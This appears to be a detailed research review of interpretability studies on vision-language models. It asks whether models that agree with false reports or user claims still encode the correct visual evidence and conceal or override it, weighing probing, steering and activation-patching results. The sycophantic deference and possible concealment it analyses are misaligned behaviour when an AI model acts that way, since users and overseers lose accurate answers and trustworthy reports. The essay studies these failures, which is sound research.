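Here $r$ is the average contribution of each kind of report, $c$ is the contribution of the mismatch itself, and 0.30 is the difference between 65.2% and 34.8%. If $c$ is small, steering mostly pushes InternVL2 towards the state it is in when it reads a normal report. There is no reason for that to produce "contradicts", whether or not the model is concealing anything.

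### What the failed interventions rule out

Even if the data are balanced, someone who believes in concealment could object to the steering test. If the model detects mismatches and suppresses the verdict, its state on mismatched pairs contains both processes, so amplifying that state amplifies both. A better steering direction would run from cases where the model says "supports" to cases where it says "contradicts", but there were hardly any of the second kind. On mismatched pairs, the model never said "contradicts" when all three options were available, and rarely did when "inconclusive" was removed. Another problem is that the steering begins at layer 25, after the patching effect peaks at layer 20.

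The sample also looks small. The steering percentages all fit a total of 59 outputs, which would mean that "inconclusive" replies rose from five to ten. Even with no contradictions in 59 replies, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. As a control, Eldagla and colleagues steered matched pairs and again got no contradictions, but they don't report whether hedging rose there too. If it did, the mismatch doesn't explain the extra hedging.

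They acknowledge that their direction is coarse. They could reply that concealment is the stronger claim, so its defenders should find a direction that brings out "contradicts". This is reasonable. But if the probe has found only a text cue, that would remove both the internal signal that the sycophancy mask hypothesis was based on and the evidence that the conflict registers as uncertainty.

The forced-choice test has a different weakness. It assumes that a model concealing the contradiction would answer "inconclusive", but InternVL2 mostly answered "supports", and it can keep doing so when "inconclusive" is removed. An uncertain model should change its answers, because if it has to guess, some of its guesses should be "contradicts", but hardly any of InternVL2's answers were.

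Eldagla and colleagues have a good answer to this. A model can be uncertain about what an X-ray shows and still assign a high probability to the report being right. Suppose it starts with a 95% probability that a retrieved report matches its image, which is odds of 19 to 1. If the X-ray then shows something that is three times as likely when the report is wrong, the odds fall to 19 to 3, and the report is still 86% likely to be correct. If the evidence from the image is never much stronger than this, the model will answer "supports" every time, with no contrary verdict hidden behind that answer. Trusting the report may even be sensible, since it is a retrieved medical document and not a user's opinion, but for the same reason the result may not carry over to a user's false claim.

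This view treats uncertainty as a measurable matter of degree, but the study's measurements don't support it. Output entropy, the most direct measure of how unsure a model is about its reply, had an AUC of 0.466 (p = 0.242), so it didn't distinguish mismatched from matched pairs. The drop in attention is also weak evidence. Correcting for having tested both measures doubles its p-value to 0.066, and normal and abnormal reports of different lengths would dilute attention to the image by different amounts. The fading of the patching effect by layer 30 doesn't favor this view, because any of the views would predict it. By then, visual information has had most of the network's layers to move from the image tokens to later ones.

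Most of the models also rarely labeled mismatched pairs inconclusive. Qwen2-VL did so for at most 0.8% of them, and the LLaVA models never did. Only InternVL2 used the label at a noticeable rate, on abnormal reports paired with normal X-rays. Eldagla and colleagues don't report three-way verdicts for matched pairs, so InternVL2 might use it just as often when an abnormal report is correct.

Apart from *When Truth Is Overridden*, the best support for a role for uncertainty comes from *When Modalities Conflict* (2025), which used a toy dataset where the image or the text could be made harder to reason about. Models followed an input less often when they were more uncertain about it relative to the other input. The paper measured uncertainty by giving the model each input alone, which nobody has done for InternVL2 and these X-rays. It also found that models have a fixed preference for one kind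 of input, which can outweigh the difference in uncertainty.

### Whether the models can read X-rays or report conflicts

A model that can't detect the abnormality has no hidden answer and may not even be uncertain. Eldagla and colleagues didn't check whether their models could interpret the X-rays without a report, and they list this check as future work.

Evidence from other X-rays is discouraging. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested whether six models could tell if a named finding was present. Qwen2-VL detected 20.8% of the findings that were there and rejected 88.8% of those that weren't. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 54.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. LLaVA-NeXT scored exactly 50.0%. GPT-5.1 and BiomedCLIP both reached about 74%, so models can do better than chance on this task.

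Qwen2-VL's default answer also seems to depend on the form of the question. It tended to say "no" when Wang and Li asked about a finding, but it supported 99.6% of the abnormal reports that Eldagla and colleagues paired with normal X-rays. A default answer can lead a model to report almost no contradictions. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) replaced the photos with black images and asked a model whether each image supported or contradicted a sentence. The model got only about 1% of the contradictions right, and it invented visual details to support the sentences.

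Even when the image is easy to read, some of these models almost never report a conflict. In *CLASH*, Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko (2025) paired everyday photos with captions that were wrong about one object or attribute. They asked models about that detail and offered "conflicting information" as one of four answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B chose it 0.13% of the time and Qwen2-VL-7B 1.21%, compared with 86.8% for GPT-5. Yet 45.4% of the time, Qwen2-VL gave the answer that matched the photo, without mentioning the conflict. When such a model doesn't report a conflict, that is therefore weak evidence about what it has read from the image.

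Popordanoska and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 15,000 examples. On open-ended questions, its rate of reporting conflicts rose from 0% to 76.9%, while its accuracy on consistent pairs stayed at 91%. Someone who favours concealment could say that training got the model to report a verdict it already had, while Eldagla and colleagues could say that training taught it to compare the two sources. The replies alone don't show which explanation is right.

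### The best evidence for a suppressed finding

The best case for a concealed answer comes from Kale and Bajwa (2026), *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 432 X-rays of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with air around it) in which radiologists had outlined the abnormality. The model answered no every time it was asked whether there was a pneumothorax, including on the X-rays with the 144 largest pneumothoraces. A probe on the hidden state that produces the answer separated these X-rays from negative ones with an AUC of 0.716. Kale and Bajwa conclude that the model represents the finding but suppresses it at the output.

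In a second collection, ChestX-ray14, the model again never answered yes, and on positive cases it gave "yes" a share of only 2.6%. But when Kale and Bajwa ranked the X-rays by the log ratio of "yes" to "no", a score built like the MDR, the AUC was 0.586. The scores contained some information about the finding, but it never changed the answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) found a more extreme gap in text-only models, which sometimes ranked a correct answer above every wrong one yet failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. Eldagla and colleagues recorded only the single most likely reply, so they could have missed such a gap. Ranking their pairs by the log ratio of "contradicts" to "supports" would be a finer test than forced choice.

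Eldagla and colleagues could answer that an AUC of 0.716 falls far short of showing a settled answer. Lingshu-7B, a medical version of the same model, detects most pneumothoraces and reaches 0.851. The probe may also respond to chest drains, because an outline confirms that air is present but doesn't rule out a drain. On ChestX-ray14 the probe reached only 0.545, below the model's own yes/no scores, so it found nothing there that those scores lacked. There was also no false text, so Qwen2.5-VL's "no" answers aren't due to deference.

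### A control that could decide

Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, have already built most of the missing control, using the same Indiana collection. Their earlier design inserted errors into reports, and systems could score well by reading the report alone. They then took two reports, one that affirms a finding and one that doesn't, and paired each with evidence for the finding and with evidence against it. A checker that reads only the report therefore gets exactly half right.

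Their evidence consists of scores from an image classifier, not the X-rays themselves, but the design would work with X-rays. Let $s(i, r)$ be a probe's mismatch score for image $i$ and report $r$, with subscripts $n$ for normal and $a$ for abnormal. The quantity to measure is

$$\big[s(i_n, r_a) + s(i_a, r_n)\big] - \big[s(i_n, r_n) + s(i_a, r_a)\big]$$

A probe that reads only the report, giving every normal report 0.7 and every abnormal one 0.3, gets (0.3 + 0.7) − (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.

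Cheng and colleagues' results also show that a model can have the evidence and still fail to compare it with the report, so perception isn't the only thing to check. A small language model that received the classifier scores as text judged only 52.7% of pairs correctly before training. After training on 1,816 examples, it judged 98.5% correctly.

To distinguish concealment from uncertainty, an experimenter should use only X-rays that the model reads correctly without a report, and confirm that the model can answer "contradicts" when a report is absurdly wrong. If the crossed probe then stays near chance, the model doesn't register the conflict, and neither explanation applies. If the signal is weak and the model's reading of the X-ray becomes less certain when the wrong report appears, the result would support Eldagla and colleagues. If the signal is nearly perfect and the model's reading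 stays correct and confident while it answers "supports", unresolved uncertainty can't be the explanation. The model might then be concealing the conflict, or it might be reading the X-ray correctly but failing to use that reading in the last step.

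## How often the evidence is encoded when the answer is wrong

A vision-language model can override or conceal a correct reading of a photo only if it has encoded the evidence for that reading. The first test of the four views is therefore how often the model has encoded this evidence when it answers wrongly. If it usually has not, late-layer override could explain only a minority of failures, and better vision would be the main remedy.

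Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimate that the model had encoded the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Their questions contain no false claims, so these figures relate only indirectly to deference.

### Measuring the evidence for one answer

The study uses 6,074 photos in which annotators had outlined objects and listed their attributes. Each question asks for the colour, material or shape of one object and lists the permitted answers (eleven for colour). Suppose a photo shows a red traffic light and the model answers "green". Veikherman and colleagues measure the evidence for "red" as follows.

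1. Take the image tokens that cover the traffic light.
2. At each layer, apply a layer readout to these tokens, which ranks every word in the vocabulary.
3. For each token, compute the fraction of the other colour words that rank below "red".
4. Average over the tokens.

This gives one number per layer, and these numbers form the evidence vector. A logistic regression then learns to turn the vector into a probability by separating colours that annotators marked as present on an object from colours they marked as absent. The training labels describe the photo, not the hidden states, because nobody can directly label whether a model has encoded a colour.

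The model also has to find the traffic light. To test whether it does, Veikherman and colleagues built a similar vector from the rank of the object's name and trained a probe to tell the object's region from the rest of the photo. The amount of attention from the object's name in the question to each region worked better as a signal. They count the evidence as encoded only if the object probe and the attribute probe both detect it. The best combination has an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

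### Why the result is a range

Even a good probe sometimes misses evidence that is there or reports evidence that isn't. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors with encoded evidence, $d$ the probe's detection rate on those errors, and $f$ its false-detection rate on the rest. The share of errors in which the probe reports evidence is then

$$p = d\mu + f(1-\mu), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu = \frac{p-f}{d-f}.$$

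Only $p$ can be observed, so Veikherman and colleagues alter the photos to bound $d$ and $f$. For the lower bound, they add noise to the object and assume that the probe indicates evidence at least as often on these degraded objects as on clean ones whose evidence the model did not encode. They also set $d$ to 1, the least favourable value for their claim. For the upper bound, they blur everything except the object, use the resulting detection rate as the smallest plausible $d$, and set $f$ to 0.

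LLaVA's lower bound of 77.5% implies a false-detection rate of about 31%, because (0.844 − 0.307)/(1 − 0.307) = 0.775. The same formula gives the last two rows below.

| | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in which the probe reports evidence | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| Lower bound on the true share | 77.5% | 61.0% |
| False-detection rate that the lower bound assumes | 31% | 23% |
| False-detection rate that would lower the true share to 50% | 69% | 40% |

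LLaVA's upper bound comes to 95% or 97%, depending on whether the starting rate is 84.4% or the 86.5% that the study gives elsewhere.

Tests on noise-degraded photos may underestimate the rate of false detections. A model could recognise a banana without encoding its colour, and the image tokens might still rank "yellow" highly because bananas are usually yellow. The probe would then detect a colour that the model never read from the photo. Noise damages the banana's shape as well as its colour, so the degraded photos would produce fewer of these errors. The problem is probably limited, because a model that relies on typical colours is usually right when the colour is typical. Still, a false-detection rate of 40% would be enough to remove Qwen's majority, so its result has less room for error than LLaVA's.

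### What passes as evidence

The evidence score doesn't require the correct colour to rank first. If every image token on the traffic light ranks "green" first and "red" second, "red" still outranks nine of the ten other colours and scores about 0.9. The probe may therefore count the evidence as encoded even when the image tokens support the wrong answer more strongly. A high score isn't enough to establish late-layer override, which requires a middle layer to have favoured the image answer. Scoring the model's wrong answers with the same probe would show how often both colours count as encoded.

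An intervention provides some independent support for the probe. Veikherman and colleagues multiplied the attention weight on the object's region by about seven before rescaling. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected evidence and 12% of the others, but made just under 5% of the correct answers wrong. The probe therefore detects something that matters for the answer. Still, three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, and the 12% suggests that the probe missed some evidence or that some corrections happened by chance.

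Evidence can also appear too late to be useful. In Qwen, the readout for colour improves sharply near the end of the network, when few layers remain to carry the information to the answer position. The colour may be present earlier in a form that the readout misses, so this doesn't show that Qwen encodes colour late. Still, "encoded but unused" can include evidence that had little chance of reaching the answer position in a usable form.

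### Evidence in the vision encoder

The share of wrong answers for which the evidence is encoded can depend on whether it is measured in the vision encoder or the language model. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, asked three models for the coordinates of points in simple scatter plots. As the plots became more crowded, LLaMA-3.2's accuracy at listing coordinates fell from 91% to 20%. Yet linear probes on each model's vision encoder recovered the coordinates of every point in the test plots.

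That result covers all test plots, not only errors, but a probe that scores 100% overall was also right on every error. In the language layers of LLaVA-OneVision, however, probe accuracy dropped sharply and didn't recover. We would therefore find the evidence in essentially every error if we probed the encoder, but in fewer if we probed the language layers.

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) examined photos whose content hardly affects the model's answer. Zhang blurred the region that each question asks about and measured the change in the model's next-word distribution. For 83 of 200 photos, blurring caused almost no change in Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhang then trained probes on the vision encoders of six models to tell the clean version of each photo from the blurred one.

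| | The 83 insensitive photos | Sensitive control photos |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on the vision encoder | 72–79% | 86–91% |
| Answers whose top word changed (insensitive photos only) | 2–11% | |

Zhang subtracts the change rate from the probe accuracy, gets a gap of 66 to 71 points for every model, and infers that the encoder carries information that the language model doesn't use. But a probe that guesses would be right half the time, so even an encoder with no information would show a gap of 39 to 48 points. The probe's lower accuracy on insensitive photos also suggests that part of the problem is that the encoder represents the blur more weakly in those photos.

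These accuracies don't measure how often the evidence is encoded when the answer is wrong. Among the 20% of questions with the smallest response to blurring, Qwen3-VL answered only 10.5% incorrectly on POPE and 15.0% on a second benchmark, MMVP. The probe also detects blurring rather than the object or its colour, and an encoder could capture the loss of sharp edges in a patch without capturing what the patch showed.

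### Workers and excavators

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) comes closer to counting errors. Zhou pasted the same worker into 355 construction scenes twice, once near an excavator and once far from it, and asked models whether the worker was close enough to be struck. Qwen2.5-VL-7B labeled 74% of the far images hazardous, and InternVL3.5-8B labeled all of them hazardous. A linear probe on Qwen's hidden states separated near from far images with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for the model's own answer score. The corresponding figures for InternVL were 0.91 and 0.63.

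Zhou sorted Qwen's 263 false alarms by whether the probes' readings were correct. In 154 of them (58.6%), the probes detected the worker and the excavator and correctly placed the worker far away. In 47 the near/far probe was wrong, and in 22 a probe missed the worker or the excavator. These categories, as defined, should cover every case, but 40 are unaccounted for. If the readings were correct in all 40, the share would rise to 74%. But a probe that guesses between near and far is right half the time, so the 47 wrong readings suggest about as many correct guesses. Removing these lowers the range to roughly 41% to 56%.

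InternVL allows a cleaner estimate. It labeled every image hazardous, so its errors were exactly the far images rather than a selected group of hard cases. The near/far probe had a balanced accuracy of 83%. If the probe was equally accurate on near and far images, it classified about 83% of InternVL's errors correctly, or about 66% after the same allowance for guessing.

These estimates may hold only for the pasted images. On 140 unedited photos, the near/far probe trained on Qwen fell to an AUC of 0.521, close to chance. The edited pairs might contain a simpler cue than distance, since a worker moved away from the excavator will often end up nearer the edge of the picture. The unedited photos also show several workers from varied viewpoints, and their hazard labels reflect human judgment. The probe could therefore have failed because it learned too narrow a version of distance, not because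 Qwen lacks the information.

### A probe that needs no photo

A probe can seem to find the evidence in a convincing share of a model's wrong answers without detecting anything in the image. Suppose a researcher asks a model 400 questions about whether objects are present, then trains a probe to predict absence from the hidden state at the object's name. The counts in this example are invented.

| Object in the question | Present | Absent | Probe's "absent" score |
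|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Car | 80 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Surfboard | 20 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Giraffe | 10 | 90 | 0.9 |

This probe has learned only how often each object is absent, yet it is right 340 times out of 400 and has an AUC of 0.875. If the model wrongly answers "yes" for half of the absent objects in each row, it makes 100 errors, and the probe labels 85 of them "absent". The researcher would conclude that the model had encoded the absence in 85% of its errors.

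Shuffling the labels before training wouldn't expose the mistake. It breaks the link between giraffes and absence along with every other pattern, so a probe trained on shuffled labels would score at chance whether or not the original probe relied on that link. The check detects probes flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. Hong and Quan's blank-image probes passed it, so that flexibility is unlikely to explain their results, but the check doesn't identify the cue the probes used.

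Keeping related images in the same fold, the portion of the data held out for testing, prevents a probe from relying on scenes from its training data, but it doesn't help with giraffes either, because they appear in every fold. Zhou kept both images of each pair together for this reason. Memorizing a scene would mislead a near/far probe, though, because the two images in a pair have opposite labels. The precaution matters most when near-copies share a label, such as two crops of the same empty bench.

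A text-only baseline reveals the problem, because a classifier given only the object's name also scores 0.875. The absence probes in *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* scored far higher than a text-only baseline, while the chest X-ray probes in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* did no better than one.

For another comparison, Zhang used a version of CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions) that none of the six models contains. It detected the blur in the insensitive photos with 82% accuracy, slightly above all six encoders. The blur is therefore fairly easy to detect, and a probe accuracy of 75% is weak evidence of anything special to these models.

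A probe is less likely to pass a test on new objects by accident. What the hypothetical probe learned about giraffes would not help it with dogs. Veikherman and colleagues ran such a test by leaving one colour, material or shape at a time out of training, and their probe outperformed the alternatives on the value it hadn't seen. Tartaglini and colleagues tested their probes on combinations of coordinates that were missing from training.

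A transfer test also needs photos with and without the object. Zhou reports that the worker and excavator probes carried over to unedited photos, detecting a worker in 96.4% of them and an excavator in all of them. Every photo contained both, so a probe that always outputs "present" would have scored 100%.

### From ordinary errors to false claims

When a model defers to a user's false claim, the evidence should be encoded more often than in ordinary errors, at least at the image tokens. A model that can answer the neutral question usually encodes the evidence there, and a claim made after the photo can't remove it. Veikherman and colleagues' figures of 84% and 70% also include questions that the model would get wrong under any wording.

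Even so, finding the evidence encoded at the image tokens in a high share of wrong answers doesn't favour late-layer override over the other views, because the views differ about what happens to the evidence after that point.

The results also apply better to false claims about objects in the image than to claims about objects that aren't there. Veikherman and colleagues' method can handle a user calling a red traffic light green, but not a user mentioning a dog on an empty bench, because it needs an outline around the object in the image. They trained their object probe only on photos that contained the objects, so it had no examples of absence. They suggest training on labels for the whole image instead, but haven't tested this.

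In a control close to the bench example, Zhou removed the worker from each scene but kept the question, which referred to "the visible worker". Qwen called 11% of these images hazardous, and InternVL called all 355 hazardous. Zhou used this control to test what raises the hazard score and didn't check whether InternVL's hidden states encoded the worker's absence when it gave those answers.

None of these four studies measured how often a model that defers to a false claim still encodes the correct reading at the answer position. An experimenter could measure this by taking photos that a model reads correctly when asked neutrally, then repeating the question with a true claim and with a false one. A probe trained on other objects would score the image answer against the claim answer in each case. The true claims would show whether the added sentence disrupts the probe even when nothing conflicts.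 The experimenter would then report how often the probe still favours the image answer when the model repeats the false claim, with bounds for the probe's own errors. A high rate would fit override or concealment, while a low rate would suggest that the correct reading never reached that position or that the claim had replaced it.

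## Whether the encoded evidence drives the answer

A probe can recover information that the rest of the model never uses. Information is readable if a probe or a layer readout can extract it from a hidden state. The model uses that information if changing it would change the probabilities of the possible replies. Hong and Quan's blank-image probes, for example, show only that information is readable.

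A model can also use evidence without changing its answer. If seeing an empty seat raises the probability of "there is no dog" from 2% to 20%, the model has used the photo, even though it will probably still name a breed. An experiment that counts only changed answers would miss this.

### Patching the bench example

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the encoded evidence by copying hidden states from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model receives the image of the empty bench with the message "I can see a dog on the bench. Is there a dog on it?" and answers "yes". It answers "no" when the message is only "Is there a dog on the bench?" A patching experiment on this pair has four steps.

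1. Run the neutral message (the donor run) and save the hidden states.
2. Run the false claim (the receiving run) up to a chosen layer, say layer 20 of 32.
3. Replace the state at a chosen token, here the answer position, with the donor's state from the same layer.
4. Let the remaining layers run normally and record the probability of the donor's answer, "no".

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* measures the change with a restoration score:

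$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{receiving}}}{P_{\text{donor}} - P_{\text{receiving}}}$$

If "no" has a probability of 0.9 in the donor run, 0.1 in the receiving run and 0.5 after the patch, R is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the patch has closed half the gap. Other studies count flips, cases where the top answer changes.

Some results follow from the choice of tokens and layer, whatever the model has learned.

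| States copied | At an early layer | At the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer position only | Little effect is likely, because later layers can still read the photo and the message | The donor's answer always appears |
| All image tokens | Tests whether later layers still depend on these tokens | No effect, because nothing reads them afterwards |
| Every token | The donor's answer always appears | The donor's answer always appears |

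The bottom row holds because each layer computes its states only from the previous layer's states. Once every state in a layer matches the donor's, the rest of the computation matches too.

In the bench example, copying the image tokens would change nothing at any layer, because both runs contain the same photo and it comes before the message. Testing those tokens requires a donor run with a different photo.

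### A null result at single positions

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) reports that when a model answers wrongly, the correct answer is often readable in the middle layers, but that patching those layers doesn't correct the answer. The study uses 200 errors from each of three models on POPE's adversarial questions, which ask about either objects in the photo or absent objects that often appear alongside them. The correct answer counts as readable if it is the readout's top word in any of a range of middle layers.

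Zhang sorts the errors into three categories. An error counts as Prior-Override if the model gave the answer it is said to lean towards ("yes" for LLaVA, "no" for the other two), whatever the middle layers favoured. The remaining errors count as Encoded-but-Disconnected if the correct answer was readable and as Perception Failure if it wasn't.

| Model | Correct answer readable | Prior-Override | Encoded-but-Disconnected | Perception Failure | Answers corrected by patching |
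|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.5% | 52 | 148 | 0 | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.0% | 158 | 18 | 24 | 0 of 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.5% | 84 | 16 | 100 | At most 1 of 50 |

Each patch replaced the whole hidden state at one position (the first token, the last image token or the last text token). Because the samples were small, the true correction rates could still be as high as 7%, 8% and 11%. Zhang concludes that the readable answer doesn't causally drive the reply.

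The choice of donors makes this null result almost inevitable. Each donor was a run that the model had answered correctly, and its correct answer differed from the receiving run's. Suppose the receiving run shows the empty bench and the model wrongly answers "yes". The donor must then be a run in which the model correctly answered "yes". Copying the donor's state should leave the answer at "yes", but Zhang counts a flip only if the answer becomes "no", so even a state with complete control over the answer would score zero.

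Zhang chose these donors so that a donor's answer couldn't simply be copied into the receiving run. That concern is reasonable because a "no" copied from another photo reveals little about a "no" already readable in the receiving run. But the design can't detect a state that does control the answer. It would be better to remove the readable "no" from the receiving run and check whether "yes" becomes more likely.

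The answers readable in the middle layers may not reflect the photos. Zhang reports that these layers favoured "yes" in 95% to 100% of the errors where the model wrongly said "no", but favoured "no" in under 5% of the errors where it wrongly said "yes". LLaVA wrongly said "no" 148 times, or in 74% of its errors. If its middle layers favoured "yes" for every photo, the correct answer would be readable in 74% of errors, close to the reported 74.5%. The forum post that applied the J-lens to LLaVA-1.5 found such a constant preference for "yes".

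A false claim about a dog produces a wrong "yes", and the correct answer was hardly ever readable in errors of that kind. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because Zhang's category counts for Qwen imply that "no" was readable in 18 of its 42 wrong "yes" answers (43%). LLaVA's mix of errors in Zhang's sample is also odd, because three quarters are wrong "no" answers, whereas Kim and colleagues' results on adversarial POPE questions imply that about three quarters of LLaVA-1.5's errors are wrong "yes" answers.

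Zhang also added LLaVA's layer-12 word scores to its final ones, an intervention similar to CALRD. This corrected 122 of 142 Encoded-but-Disconnected errors and none of 51 Prior-Override errors. For LLaVA, the first category contains the wrong "no" answers and the second contains the wrong "yes" answers, so a constant push towards "yes" would produce the same pattern. Zhang acknowledges that applying the method to every question doesn't raise overall accuracy.

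When Zhang patched single attention heads in InternVL3, head 2 in layer 20 stood out. Replacing its output with a donor's corrected 13 of 50 errors, and 16 of 50 in a second sample. In the second sample, a random vector of the same size corrected 7 errors, and patching a neighbouring head corrected none. Because the donors supported the wrong answer, these corrections probably came from disrupting the head rather than from transferring a correct answer. The search in Qwen found no head with an effect, but the size of that search is unclear. Zhang reports 12,600 patched runs, while the listed numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs multiply to 100,800.

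### Patching the image tokens

The last image token is only one of hundreds, so Zhang's experiment couldn't test the whole image. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tests it in nine models, using recoloured photos from the same dataset as the blue strawberry. The model is shown a blue banana in the receiving run and the original yellow one in the donor run, and is asked for the colour in both. The blue banana conflicts with what the model has learned about bananas, but no user makes a false claim.

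They patched each model near its crossover, the layer where the readout at the answer position starts to favour the photo's colour over the usual one. For six of the models, the table shows the number of photos, out of 100, for which the answer flipped from the photo's colour to the usual one.

| Model | Every token copied | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
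| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Copying only the last token left 90% to 98% of outputs unchanged and flipped at most 1% to the usual colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that last-token patching fails in vision-language models because the visual information is spread over many tokens.

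The contrast with copying every token is weak evidence for this, since copying every token always reproduces the donor's answer. The every-token column shows only how often a model gives the photo's colour for the blue banana and the usual colour for the yellow one. The image-token column is more informative because it shows that the answer still depends on the image tokens at this depth, in some models almost entirely.

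Qwen2-VL-7B also shows that a null result for one group of tokens can be misleading. Copying only its text tokens flipped no answers, copying only its image tokens flipped 57, and copying all tokens flipped 82. At least 25 flips therefore required both groups, so the text tokens must have carried some of the information even though copying them alone had no effect.

None of the 900 patched runs flipped towards the photo's colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take this as confirmation that the influence runs in one direction, but the donor photo shows a yellow banana, so nothing in it supports "blue". "Yellow" is both the correct answer for that photo and the usual colour of a banana, so the patch replaces one photo's evidence with another's. The flips are good evidence that the models follow their image tokens, but not that learned knowledge overrode those tokens.

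The flips also come only from runs where the model correctly answered "blue". When the model wrongly called the blue banana yellow, a "yellow" donor can't flip the answer. The patching results therefore can't explain the failures that the paper's title refers to.

### Probes and steering on the same photos

For those failures, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues rely on other measurements. Linear probes one tenth of the way through the network had AUCs between 0.865 and 1.000 in seven models. The probes' confidence differed by less than 0.03 between cases where the model went on to give the photo's colour and cases where it gave the usual one. The distance between a model's hidden states for the recoloured and original photos was also similar in both sets of cases. They conclude that the models register the photo's colour but fail when choosing between it and the usual one.

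It is less clear that the probes detect the *colour* itself. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attributes would be a more targeted test. If their probes only separate recoloured photos from originals, they may be detecting signs of editing. In LLaVA-NeXT, the probe's average confidence was 0.52 in both groups, so the equality may only reflect low confidence in both.

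The layer readouts also show a different order from late-layer override. Depending on the model, the photo's colour overtook the usual colour at average depths of 36% to 71% and was ahead at the last layer for 58% to 96% of photos. The late layers usually favoured the image answer in this test, but no text in the prompt argued against it.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then tried to improve the answers by steering. They subtracted the average hidden state on original photos from the average on recoloured ones and added the difference to the hidden state at every token. They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a longer list of features, most of them inactive. With this method, they raised the features that were more active for recoloured photos and lowered those more active for originals.

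The best gain was 3.8 percentage points, from the autoencoder method at layer 3 of InternVL2-8B. It corrected 14 of 293 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. The best gains for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL were 2.0 and 3.4 points. At layer 26 of InternVL2, neither method gained more than 0.3 points. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that steering must act before the competition between the answers develops.

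These gains are small, and choosing the best of five layers for each model probably inflates them. The steering direction may also push the model away from an object's usual colour without helping it read the photo. Applying the same steering direction to photos of ordinary yellow bananas would show whether it makes the model deny that they are yellow.

### When the answer position starts to matter

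Last-token patching does work in vision-language models if the patch is made at a late enough layer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, patched the final prompt token at each of the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They used 197 pairs of images, each pairing an original with a version edited to change a count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. The model counted correctly in 138 of the originals but in only 6 of the edited versions.

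The donor run uses the image of the edited ostrich, and the receiving run uses the original. Zhou and colleagues measure the margin, the model's score for the edited count ("3") minus its score for the usual one ("2"). Patching had little effect in the middle layers. The average shift towards "3" rose from 0.067 at layer 26 to 0.223 at layer 27, and reached 0.301 at the last layer. Nearly all of the increase at layer 27 came from that layer's attention step.

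Patching a late state therefore moves the margin towards the correct answer for the *donor* photo. That answer is wrong for the receiving photo, which shows two legs. The result also doesn't show that a late patch can correct an error, because Zhou and colleagues report changes in the margin, not flipped answers.

A patch at the last layer always reproduces the donor's output, so the value there, 0.301, is the average effect of the edit on the margin. This effect multiplies the odds of "3" against "2" by $e^{0.301}$, or about 1.35. For example, odds of 1 to 20 for the original would become 1.35 to 20 for the edited version. The model does use the extra leg, but far too little to change most answers. At layer 27, the answer position carries 74% (0.223/0.301) of the edit's effect, compared with 22% one layer earlier.

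Probes could often read the correct count much more easily than this weak effect suggests. When the models wrongly gave the usual count, probes on a middle layer assigned the correct count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. Zhou and colleagues trained the probes on ordinary photos, so the probes can't have learned to detect the edits. But searching several layers gives more chances to find the right number by accident. Measuring how often the same probes detect a third leg on an ordinary ostrich would show how much this matters.

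Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, found much larger effects at the answer position. They used the same recoloured photo each time and asked either what colour the strawberry is "here" or what colour a strawberry is "usually". Copying the answer position's state from one question to the other could flip most answers in either direction. In all five models, most of the effect built up within a window of 7 to 16 layers that began between 52% and 76% of the way through the network.

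Both this study and the one by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues use LLaVA-NeXT-7B and photos from the same dataset. The model's crossover averages layer 13 of 32, about 40% of the way through, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues probably patched the last token before it had gathered the information that decides the answer. The later layers could then retrieve information about the blue banana from the image tokens again. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives the same explanation for a text-only model, in which patching one position had no effect in layers 0 to 17 but a clear effect in later layers.

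Depth may not be the only reason for the difference, because Lietzow and colleagues changed the question and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed the photo. A state copied from the "here" run might encode the word "blue", or it might encode only the instruction to report what the photo shows. In the second case, later layers could still extract "blue" from the photo, because the receiving run contains the same one.

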